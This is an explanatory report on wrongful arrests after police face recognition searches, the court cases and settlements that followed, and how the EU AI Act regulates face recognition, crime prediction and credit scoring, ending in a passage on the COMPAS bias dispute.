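Essex Police stopped using its live facial recognition cameras after a bias warning. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) says the force had identified potential risks to accuracy and fairness. The National Physical Laboratory then tested the Essex software, made by Corsight, and published its results in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that, with a watchlist of 18,000 images, the software recognised 89 percent of the people on the list and wrongly flagged about one in 5,700 of those who weren't. With a watchlist a tenth as long, false alerts fell to one in 57,000, as expected if they rise in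 proportion to the length of the list. Differences by sex and ethnicity were not statistically significant.

One in 5,700 is low, but a camera on a busy street may scan tens of thousands of faces in a day. Averages for strangers also understate the risk for close relatives of people on a watchlist. In February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's cameras near London Bridge flagged Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, because he looked like his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.

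Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy on live face recognition and lost in April 2026. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) explains that they did not dispute the technology in principle, but argued that the policy left officers too free to decide where to use it and whom to look for. The judges disagreed because the policy limits the cameras to crime hotspots, protected events or sites, and places where police have intelligence that a wanted person is likely to be. It also sets criteria for the watchlist, which the South Wales policy had not done adequately.

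The ruling doesn't clear the software of bias. The claimants brought no challenge under the equality duty, on which part of the Bridges case was decided. The High Court also refused to admit expert reports on the system's reach and effectiveness, because only the policy's lawfulness was at issue. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported on the day of the ruling that the claimants were set to appeal.

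Parliament may settle some of these questions first. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (4 November 2026), the Home Office promised a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force from using the technology. Police could also use only software that had passed independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. The plan doesn't require anyone to explain how the software reaches a match. The announcement also doesn't say whether forces would have to publish their thresholds, and without those the public can't tell which error rates apply.

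A week later the police inspectorate published an inspection the Home Office had requested after the laboratory's results. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports that the search tool was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some users had submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The human checks were also less reliable than the Home Office had suggested. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead, and some had acted on one without looking for enough other evidence.

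## Wrongful arrests after face recognition searches

As of June 2026, the ACLU had counted at least 15 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after relying on face recognition, according to Hoodline's *AI Mix-Up in Jacksonville Beach Slaps Pinellas Sheriff With Wrong Arrest Lawsuit* (2026). One of the first known cases involved Robert Williams, a Black man who lives in a Detroit suburb. His lawsuit produced an unusually full record of how a blurred picture led to his arrest.

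### The watch theft in Detroit

On 2 October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. He stayed for two minutes and mostly kept his back to the security cameras, which recorded his face only from above and at a distance, partly hidden by the cap. A salesperson talked to him for about 25 seconds in a well-lit part of the shop.

According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in Williams's case against the city, the police did nothing for the next five months, and then in March 2019 a detective asked for a face recognition search using a still from the video. The Michigan State Police ran the search. Such searches usually produce a list of candidates, but the report sent to Detroit named only Williams. It left out his similarity score and the other candidates, and the Detroit police didn't ask for them.

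The matching photograph came from an expired driving licence. The state also had a newer licence photo of Williams, which had not come up as a likely match. This was a warning sign, because if Williams had been the thief, both photographs should have resembled the man in the video. It didn't prove a mistake, because a change in lighting or angle can lower a score. The report also carried a notice in capital letters that it was an "investigative lead only" and not probable cause to arrest. US police must have probable cause before arresting someone, which means enough evidence to reasonably believe that the person committed the crime.

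Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May. He tried to show a photo line-up to people who had been in the store, but a Shinola representative told him that the company didn't want to force its employees to appear in court. In July he instead showed it to a security consultant who hadn't been in the store and had only watched the video. A detective had already told her that face recognition had produced a match. While Bussa stood nearby, she compared six photographs with a still from the video and picked Williams.

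Bussa asked for an arrest warrant the same day. He wrote that face recognition "came back with a hit" and that the consultant had identified Williams. He didn't mention that she had never seen the thief in person, that the still was dark and blurred, or that the match was with an expired licence. He also left out that he believed the thief had robbed other shops, and that the police had a number plate from those thefts with no connection to Williams. The supervisor who approved the request worked in timekeeping and had no investigative experience. A prosecutor and a magistrate approved it in August without receiving the video.

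Nobody had checked where Williams was at the time of the theft. He had been driving home from work, outside Detroit. Officers arrested him in his driveway on 9 January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. The day after the arrest, investigators showed him an enlarged still from the video. He held it up to his face and told them it wasn't him. He learned about the face recognition search when they turned over a sheet that showed the match.

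Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest. This account is Williams's, and Detroit later settled without admitting liability. But James Craig, the police chief at the time, said at a public hearing that the detective had done "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work".

### Why a search nearly always names someone

The larger the database, the more strangers in it will closely resemble the picture the police submit. Suppose the software has a false match rate of one in a million and the database holds photographs of 40 million people. The expected number of wrong people above the threshold is

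40,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 40

If the culprit is also in the database and scores above the threshold, the list has 41 names, and someone picked from it at random has a 2.4 percent chance of being the culprit. If the culprit isn't in the database, all 40 names are wrong. The chance that the search returns no names is practically zero.

The person at the top of the list is more likely to be the true match than anyone else on it, because true matches tend to score higher than false ones. A blurred picture weakens this tendency. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), which supported another woman's lawsuit over a wrongful arrest in Detroit, points out that a true match may appear anywhere on the list or not at all.

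A higher threshold would shorten the list but would also miss more culprits. Some systems return a fixed number of the closest faces, so every search produces candidates. Expanding the database from 4 million people to 40 million makes it more likely to include the culprit, but also raises the expected number of wrong people on the list from 4 to 40.

Craig once estimated that if police used the technology by itself, it would misidentify people 96 percent of the time. This was his impression, not a test result. Still, on any list of 25 candidates that included the culprit, 24 of the names, or 96 percent, would be wrong.

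Police usually follow a match with a photo line-up, but this is often not an independent check. After a face recognition search, the suspect is in the line-up because he looks like the culprit, so a witness may well pick him even if he is innocent. In an ordinary investigation, detectives may suspect a man for a reason unrelated to his face, such as owning the getaway car. If a witness then picks him out, that is new evidence.

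Suppose that, before the line-up, a suspect has a 20 percent chance of being guilty, and that a witness would pick the real culprit 60 percent of the time. The other figures here are also invented:

| | Ordinary suspect | Suspect found by face search |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the witness picks the suspect if guilty | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that the witness picks the suspect if innocent | 10% | 50% |
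| **Chance of guilt after the witness picks the suspect** | **60%** | **23%** |

For the ordinary suspect, the probability of guilt after the line-up is (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6. For the suspect found by the search, it is 0.12 / 0.52, or about 0.23, so the line-up has barely raised the probability from 0.2. Williams's line-up was even weaker evidence, because the consultant had no memory of the thief and was comparing Williams with the same video that had produced the match.

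### Detroit's settlement

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024. It agreed to pay him $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported for the Associated Press, and to follow new rules. The settlement is attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), and its main terms on face recognition are these:

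- Police can't arrest someone, or ask for a warrant, on the strength of a match and a line-up alone. They need further evidence that is independent and reliable, such as DNA or phone records.
- They can't hold a line-up just because of a match, and can't tell the witness that face recognition produced a lead. Only eyewitnesses may take part in photo line-ups, and the officer in charge must not know which photograph shows the suspect.
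- They can run searches only for violent crimes and first-degree home invasions.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on every lead.
- Any request for a warrant against a person named in a lead report must have the report attached. It must include the picture used for the search, any edits, and anything about the picture that makes the result less reliable. It must also give the number and dates of other photographs of the same person in the database.

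The last requirement would have drawn attention to Williams's newer licence photo. The report must also warn that a result "will always be false" if the suspect has no photograph in the database. Everything the department must disclose is a fact about the search that an officer or magistrate can understand without technical training. The department doesn't have to explain how the software compares faces.

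In Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the police say they followed only general policies when they arrested Williams and have since written a specific one that requires three independent sign-offs. This is partly true of the search, which came before the department had any policy on face recognition. But by September 2019 the department had banned face recognition searches for non-violent thefts. The policy with that ban did not require anyone to review existing leads, and officers arrested Williams four months later based on the old result.

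The settlement provided for an audit of arrests and warrants that followed face recognition searches between February 2017 and August 2023. If the police had relied only on a match, or on a match and a line-up, they had to tell the prosecutor. According to the ACLU (2024), prosecutors might then pass the information to defence lawyers. The court can enforce the settlement until June 2028. In December 2024, the ACLU knew of no other police department with equally strong protections.

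### Arrests in Florida, Nevada and Tennessee

In August 2024, police arrested Robert Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Dillon lives in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. He is now suing the Jacksonville Beach police and two sheriff's offices (ACLU, *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, 2026). According to the complaint, a sergeant ran a face recognition search in a system called FACES and told investigators that the result was "a 93% match on facial features", and the lead detective then treated Dillon as almost certainly the right man.

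A score of 93 percent measures how similar the software rates two photographs, not the probability that they show the same person. Several people on one list could score 93, although at most one of them can be the suspect. To turn the score into a probability, the detective would have needed to know how often strangers score that high, how many people were in the database, and how likely the suspect was to be one of them.

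The police also had evidence in Dillon's favour. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the warrant application left out all of the following:

- The picture used for the search was of low quality.
- A search of number plate records showed no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the county around that time.
- The suspect was a regular customer at the restaurant, which is hardly possible for someone who lives in Fort Myers.
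- Dillon had firmly denied it, and had distinctive physical features that the suspect lacked.

Number plate readers had led to searches of innocent drivers in Texas, but in Dillon's case they produced evidence that could have prevented his arrest. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that police instead used the face recognition match to counter his statement that he had been hundreds of miles away. The city told News From The States that it doesn't comment on pending litigation.

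Dillon wasn't the only innocent man arrested in the area. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026), a report from the public radio station WLRN, describes a 38-year-old man it calls Nick, whom Jacksonville sheriff's officers wrongly identified. The case cost him $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter for a time. A judge later ordered the authorities to erase the case, but a police report survived. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames the arrests on officers who treated names on a candidate list as probable cause. Another Florida man, Burgess, faced false charges of fraud and theft after a match from a grainy picture, according to *New federal lawsuit cites WESH 2 reporting on wrongful arrest* (Ban the Cams, 2026), a campaign group's summary of local reporting.

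Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent six months in jail over thefts in North Dakota. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports that she sued in September 2026, alleging that North Dakota police had treated a face recognition result as probable cause without looking for corroborating evidence. No court has ruled on her allegations. She was held far longer than Williams, who spent 30 hours in custody, even though the basic mistake was the same.

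Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* quotes a complaint by a man named Killinger, who was arrested in Reno, Nevada. According to the complaint, the arresting officer testified in January 2026 that an arrest based on face recognition required corroboration, that there was none in Killinger's case, and that the arrest should never have happened.

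### What two federal judges decided

Few judges have ruled on whether a face recognition match can justify an arrest, partly because cities have tended to settle. By the end of 2024, three lawsuits over such arrests had ended in settlements, including Williams's and one that a man named Oliver brought against Bussa, the detective in Williams's case.

Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and she spent 10 hours in jail. The warrant was based on a face recognition match and on the victim picking Woodruff's picture from a line-up. In August 2025, in the first ruling on a full record in such a case, Judge Judith Levy called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit against the officer, as Insurance Journal (2025) reports. Levy held that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown a lack of probable cause,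 and noted that the officer had not immediately known of any evidence that ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice.

Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit in Kentucky has had more success so far. Police in Florence arrested him on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque, but prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing. In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to Reuters and ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

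Kilmer had asked for qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established law. Meredith denied it at this stage. He also saw "good reason" to think that Kilmer would not have got the warrant if he had given the magistrate "a full picture" of how he came to identify Osorio as the man at the bank.

Osorio still has to prove his case, and one district judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts. The ruling is consistent with the one in Woodruff's case, because Osorio says the detective had only the match, whereas the Detroit officer also had a line-up. If other courts follow both rulings, police may be able to meet the standard by adding a line-up to a match, even though the earlier calculation suggests that a line-up can add very little evidence. Detroit's settlement is stricter than the Constitution as Levy applied it, because it requires evidence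 beyond the match and the line-up.

Meredith's conclusion about an uncorroborated match also agrees with what many police departments already tell their officers. According to Osorio's complaint, Florence's own policy treats face recognition only as a source of leads. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) states that face recognition alone doesn't establish probable cause for an arrest or search warrant.

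### Disclosure to defendants

A defendant can test a match only by finding out how the police obtained it. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court considered how much the prosecution must disclose. Prosecutors had charged Francisco Arteaga with armed robbery. New Jersey analysts found no match for the robber's picture, but the New York police then found one, and two witnesses picked Arteaga from photographs.

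Arteaga's lawyers asked for the name of the software, its source code and its error rates. They also asked for the original picture and any edited copies, the complete candidate list with its scores, details of the database, and the qualifications of the analyst who ran the search. The trial judge refused, but the appeals court reversed the decision and ordered disclosure, reasoning that nobody could know whether the material would help Arteaga until the defence had seen it.

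Only the source code has much to do with how the software works internally, and it is probably the least useful item on the list for most defendants. The candidate list is much more useful, because if another man scored almost as high as the defendant and lived near the scene, a jury might reasonably doubt that the police had charged the right person. The edited pictures also matter, because sharpening a blurred face or changing its angle can affect which people the search returns.

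The ruling applies only in New Jersey, where a legislative committee has since advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech. In Ohio, the dispute is over what police must tell the judge who issues a warrant. Cleveland police used a Clearview AI search to identify Qeyeon Tolbert as a suspect in a killing, but didn't mention this when they applied for a warrant to search his home, where they found a gun they said was the murder weapon. The ACLU of Ohio points out that Clearview's search results carry a disclaimer about their reliability.

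The trial judge excluded the evidence because the police had concealed the search, as Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* describes. Prosecutors appealed, and in 2025 the appeals court found that the police had not violated Tolbert's right to a truthful warrant application, according to *Why Facial Recognition Technology Demands A Warrant*. The litigation has continued, and the national association of defence lawyers filed a brief in April (NACDL, 2026). A judge who doesn't know about a search can't weigh its reliability, even if the match is right, as it may well have been here.

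Most defendants never get as far as Arteaga did, because they don't know there was a search. In its brief in Woodruff's case, the ACLU cites an investigation by the Washington Post, which obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations from police departments in 15 states. The Post found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about their use of the software.

The count of 15 wrongful arrests should be treated as a minimum, mainly because an innocent person may plead guilty to a lesser charge, or get the charges dropped, without ever learning why the police suspected them. Williams found out only because an investigator turned over a sheet of paper. The count also can't show how often searches lead to wrongful arrests, because nobody has a national total of searches or of the arrests that followed them. The 15 cases could be rare errors among a very large number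 of searches, or only the few that reached a lawyer.

Even Detroit's reforms don't guarantee that the defence receives the search reports. Michigan Public reported that the settlement requires police and prosecutors to tell defence lawyers when face recognition was used as evidence, but the county prosecutor's office didn't sign it. The police department's new directive requires officers to give the reports to that office whenever charges follow a search. Whether the reports then reach the defence depends on how prosecutors interpret their duty to disclose evidence.

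Some legal scholars want more general rules. Fan (2025), in *Suspecting with Data*, argues that commentators have focused too much on the constitutional limits on searches, and that rules of evidence could do more to reduce mistaken arrests, secrecy and the "mystique of machine infallibility". Jones (2026), in *The Face of Criminality*, proposes regulating the technology through special warrants. These would at least make the police tell a judge about the search. At least 20 US jurisdictions have banned police use of face recognition, according to the complaint in Dillon's case.

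### Did the police misunderstand the match or ignore the rule?

These arrests could support a demand for explainable software if officers trusted the matches because they didn't understand them. There is some evidence that officers didn't understand them. According to Williams's complaint, Bussa had no training in how face recognition works or how to judge a lead from it, and the detective in Dillon's case seems to have mistaken a similarity score for a probability. Detroit evidently saw a problem too, since it agreed to train its investigators in the technology's risks.

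But these officers needed to understand the search, not the network that compares the faces. They needed to know that a large database contains many lookalikes, that the culprit may not be in it, and that a poor picture makes mistakes more likely. Bussa might have learned from an explanation of the match that the software had relied on the shape of the nose and jaw, but he wouldn't have learned how many other men in Michigan had similar ones, or that Williams had been driving home from work.

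The evidence that police disregarded existing rules is stronger. The warning on the Williams report was in capitals, partly in red. Florence's policy allowed matches only as leads, and so did the policy that applied in Burgess's case. The Reno officer testified that he needed corroboration and had none. An officer can follow an instruction to find other evidence without knowing anything about neural networks. In several of these cases, that evidence would have been easy to find, and in Dillon's the police allegedly already had it.

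The rule that a match is "only a lead" was also too vague, because it required officers to do something more without specifying what would be enough. Bussa and the officer who arrested Woodruff both held a line-up after the match, and in Woodruff's case a federal judge accepted the result. Officers can therefore follow the rule and still arrest someone on little more than a resemblance. Detroit's new policy is an improvement because it specifies that a line-up doesn't count as the further evidence required.

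A clearer rule still depends on someone enforcing it before the arrest. In Detroit, the supervisor, the prosecutor or the magistrate could have done so, but all three approved the warrant. None of them could have learned from Bussa's request that the witness had not been in the store. Meredith's point about the "full picture" also applies to Williams's case. A magistrate who had seen the blurred still and the expired licence photo, and had been told that the witness was not in the store, would have had good reason to refuse the warrant.

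## How the EU AI Act treats the three uses

The European Union has a single law, the AI Act, that covers crime prediction, credit scoring and face recognition. In the United States, the limits on police face recognition come from local bans, one city's settlement and a few court rulings, and the rules on lending are in separate laws. The AI Act bans some predictions about people, allows credit scoring subject to a list of duties, and bans live face recognition by the police in public, with exceptions. According to European Sources Online, the European Parliament and the member states informally agreed on the text in December 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its provisions start to apply at different times.

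Most of the duties fall on providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use them. A bank that uses a scoring model is a deployer, and it is also a provider if it built the model itself.

### Predictions about people and places

Article 5 bans AI systems that predict someone's risk of committing a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone using their personal data. Recital 42, in the Act's preamble, gives examples of characteristics that can't justify such a prediction on their own, including nationality, place of residence, debts and type of car. A police force therefore can't use software that ranks residents by their risk of offending using such data alone.

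The word "solely" refers to automation in the GDPR, but to the basis of the prediction in the AI Act. A decision can therefore fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR if a person makes a real contribution to it. But an officer who approves a name on the list without adding any facts has not changed the basis of the prediction, so a routine human check shouldn't be enough to avoid the AI Act's ban.

WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) explains that the ban does not cover tools that help a person assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if the assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, detectives who have a suspect's fingerprints from the scene could still use software to help weigh the evidence. Tools that predict offending from more than profiling are high-risk, which means the Act allows them under conditions.

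Chicago's list would be a difficult case. Its scores came from an automated evaluation of personal data, and most of the people on it were not suspects in any particular crime, so the ban would probably apply. The police could reply that arrests are verifiable facts, and that the score partly predicted who would be shot. The Act classes predictions about victims as high-risk but does not ban them.

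PredPol's forecasts would be lawful, because the ban covers only "risk assessments of natural persons" and PredPol assessed city blocks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* also place such forecasts outside the ban. The guidelines are not binding, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 28* notes, but on this point they follow the Act's wording closely. Forecasts about places are also not on the list of high-risk uses, so the Act would not require anyone to test such a program for feedback loops or unequal effects, even if a European police force used it to send patrols to the same neighbourhoods every day.

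### What a lender has to do

Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, includes AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud. The main duties for these systems are:

- **Data.** Under Article 10, training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The provider must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest never ran such a test on its student loan model.
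- **Documentation.** The provider must describe how it built and tested the system, and the system must keep logs.
- **Information for the deployer.** Article 13 requires enough transparency "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups.
- **Human oversight.** Under Article 14, the people in charge must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output". Earnest's employees, who had to guess why the model had refused an applicant, would have had trouble doing this sensibly.

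The information required by Article 13 goes to the bank, not the borrower. But the bank must tell borrowers that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, the bank must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and notify the national authority of the results. None of these duties requires an interpretable model.

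Article 86 requires the deployer to give borrowers "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

This right is broader than the GDPR's in one respect, because the decision only has to be "on the basis of" the system's output. A lender can't avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. The right also covers decisions other than refusals, so Jamie Heinemeier Hansson could have tried to use it to ask about her low credit limit, although she would have had to show that the limit affected her significantly.

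*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that called for the right, argues that people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without it. A contribution published by AlgoSoc is less optimistic about the right because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it may add little for loans because of the new consumer credit directive.

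Article 86 also leaves unclear who owes the explanation when a bank buys a score from a company like SCHUFA. If the bank counts as the deployer, it may be able to say only that the score was too low. If SCHUFA counts as the deployer because it runs the system, the bank can reply that it used a score, not an AI system. The EU's highest court closed a similar gap in the GDPR by treating the score itself as a decision, but it has not ruled on Article 86.

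Some credit formulas may fall outside the Act. It defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and Recital 12 excludes systems that only follow rules people have written. People chose the inputs and weights in Earnest's early scorecard, so it might not count as an AI system.

The most useful recent change came in July 2026, when the EU widened the Act's permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. Providers and deployers of any AI system can now do so if it is strictly necessary and they meet strict safeguards. This would make it easier to run the kind of test that New York ran on the Apple Card. But the permission explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias, and the duty to do so under Article 10 doesn't apply yet.

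### Live cameras and recorded pictures

Police may not use live face recognition in public places unless their country has passed a law allowing it. That law can permit its use only to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or a threat to someone's life or safety, or to find suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete everything if it is refused.

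The policy that London's police successfully defended in court would not meet these conditions. It lets them set up cameras at crime hotspots and check passers-by against a watchlist. In the EU, a force would need a specific search that fits one of the permitted purposes, and a watchlist of shoplifters would not qualify.

The Commission justifies the strict treatment partly by the number of people scanned, since even a 0.1 percent error rate matters in a large crowd. If 100,000 people pass through a station in a day, that rate produces 100 false alerts. If five wanted people also pass through and the software recognises them all, fewer than one alert in 20 is correct.

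The Act treats searches of recorded pictures as high-risk. Article 26 gives the police up to 48 hours to request authorisation for a search, and it exempts "the initial identification of a potential suspect" if the search is based on verifiable facts linked to the offence. This is looser than the Commission's summary, which says that these searches require prior authorisation. The exemption appears to cover the search that led to Robert Williams's arrest, because the Detroit police were trying to identify a thief from a picture. They would have needed authorisation if they had already suspected Williams and wanted to look for him in recorded video.

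Article 26 also forbids the police to base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on a face recognition match. That would help someone like Alain Vizcay Osorio, but perhaps not Williams or Porcha Woodruff, because the police also relied on a line-up in their cases.

Article 14 adds a check by "at least two natural persons" with suitable training before anyone acts on an identification. But EU or national law can exempt the police from this check on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

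The right to an explanation in Article 86 could help people whom the police have wrongly matched, since an explanation of the AI system's "role" would at least reveal that the police had run a face recognition search. Williams learned of the search in his case only by accident. But EU or national law can make exceptions to this right, and police are the deployers most likely to get them.

### The failures that lawmakers cited

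The Act's recitals describe kinds of harm without naming the famous cases. Recital 58 says that credit scoring may "perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination", and Recital 32 says that inaccurate face identification can produce biased results. Earlier documents in the legislative record were more specific.

Before proposing the Act, the Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which cited *Gender Shades* and research on bias in predicting whether young offenders in Catalonia would reoffend. However, the law that followed mainly concerns identifying people, which *Gender Shades* did not test.

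On predictive policing, American experience had more influence. In an October 2021 resolution, the European Parliament noted that several US cities had stopped using such systems after audits. It also said that police in New York City and Cambridge, Massachusetts, had told visiting members of the Parliament that they had dropped their programs, partly because the programs were ineffective and discriminatory. The Parliament therefore opposed predictions about individuals or groups based on past behaviour, location or similar characteristics.

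The Commission's 2021 proposal treated predictions of individual offending as high-risk. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to ban them, and to ban live face recognition in public with no exceptions. Its ban on predictions did not include the word "solely". The final text is a compromise with the member states, which wanted to leave the police more options. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) credits the campaign groups EDRi, AlgorithmWatch and Access Now with an important role in extending the Commission's list of bans.

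### The dates after July 2026

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force a week before that date. The regulation is separate from the proposals to change Article 22 of the GDPR.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting offending solely from profiling or personality | 2 February 2025 |
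| Ban on live police face recognition, with exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 86, right to an explanation | 2 August 2026, on paper |
| High-risk duties for credit scoring and police systems, including searches of recorded pictures | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The last date doesn't affect any of the three uses.

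Article 86 formally still applies from the general date of 2 August 2026, because it is in Chapter IX and the new timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. But the right it grants covers only decisions based on a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections.

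A borrower refused a loan today would do better to rely on the GDPR or the consumer credit directive than on the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act. The borrower could argue that this right already exists because Annex III lists credit scoring, but the lender seems to have the better argument. It could reply that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that under the amended Article 111 the Act applies to operators of older high-risk systems "only if" the design changes significantly after the high-risk rules take effect. Read literally, this excludes every credit model now in use from Article 86 until someone significantly redesigns it. No court is known to have decided the question.

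The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. A provider can keep selling new copies of an exempt system as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change, so a police force could run old face recognition software for more than three years without meeting the high-risk duties. The exemption therefore gives police and vendors a reason to keep outdated algorithms.

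### Objections from campaigners, police and companies

Civil-liberties groups wanted the complete ban on live face recognition that the Parliament had voted for. When negotiators agreed on exceptions instead, Amnesty International called the outcome a "devastating global precedent". One of the campaigners' main worries is that even rare searches require cameras and software to be kept ready, and that governments will later use them for other purposes. They also object that the ban on crime prediction includes the word "solely" and doesn't cover predictions about places. Police must register their high-risk systems, but only supervisors can see that part of the EU database, so residents still can't look up what their local force uses.

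Member states defended the exceptions because a complete ban would limit what police could do. Officers with a photograph of an abducted child, for example, could not use software to look for the child on a station's cameras. This is a strong argument for a narrow exception, but a weaker one for including 16 kinds of crime. The annual reports the Act requires on live face recognition may eventually show how often it finds the people police are looking for.

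Companies complained mainly about costs and timing. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including the bank BNP Paribas, asked for a two-year pause. They had a point about timing, because the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that were supposed to show companies how to comply. The Omnibus describes the burden as "heavier than expected" but leaves most of the duties in place for new systems.

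Enforcement is also behind schedule. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026, a year after the deadline for appointing authorities, only a few countries had told the Commission who their contact point for supervision was. In May the Commission reviewed the bans and concluded it was too early to assess how they were working.

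## The argument from these failures to explainable models

People who want the law to require explanations often point to failures in policing, lending and face recognition. Their argument has four steps:

1. Automated systems in these fields have harmed people.
2. The harm went unnoticed because nobody could see why the systems decided as they did.
3. Explanations would have exposed the harm.
4. The law should therefore require explanations.

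Hardly anyone denies that some of these systems did harm, although New York's inquiry into the Apple Card found no unlawful discrimination. People disagree about whether opacity hid the harm and whether explanations would have revealed it. The argument for explainable models also depends on there being no cheaper remedy that would work as well.

The strength of the argument depends on what the explanations are for. Some people want them to help developers find errors. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) describes software that predicts which police officers are at risk of misconduct. Investigators often rule on an incident long after it happened. If developers train the model on completed case files, it can learn from rulings that won't exist yet when the police need a forecast, so it will do well in tests and badly in use. A list of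 the model's most important inputs would reveal the mistake, because the status of the investigation would be near the top. This is a good reason for developers to use explanation techniques, but it doesn't justify a law that entitles the public to explanations.

Others want explanations so that people can contest decisions. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, defended Article 86 of the AI Act on this ground in 2026, and the EU's highest court reasoned similarly about CK's failed credit check. There is also a moral argument that institutions owe people reasons as a matter of respect, whether or not the reasons expose a mistake.

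### COMPAS and the dispute over race

COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe (later renamed equivant), is the dominant example in this debate. Courts use it to score defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime. The scores inform decisions about bail, sentencing and supervision after an arrest, so COMPAS isn't predictive policing.

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, which uses them mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and looked up what each person did over the next two years. The table uses the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. "Reoffended" means a new arrest, and "flagged" means a medium or high score.

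| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged, among those who didn't reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Share not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

The journalists stressed the two middle rows. In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant rejected the charge of bias and appealed to "predictive parity", meaning that a flag implies about the same risk for either race, as in the last row.

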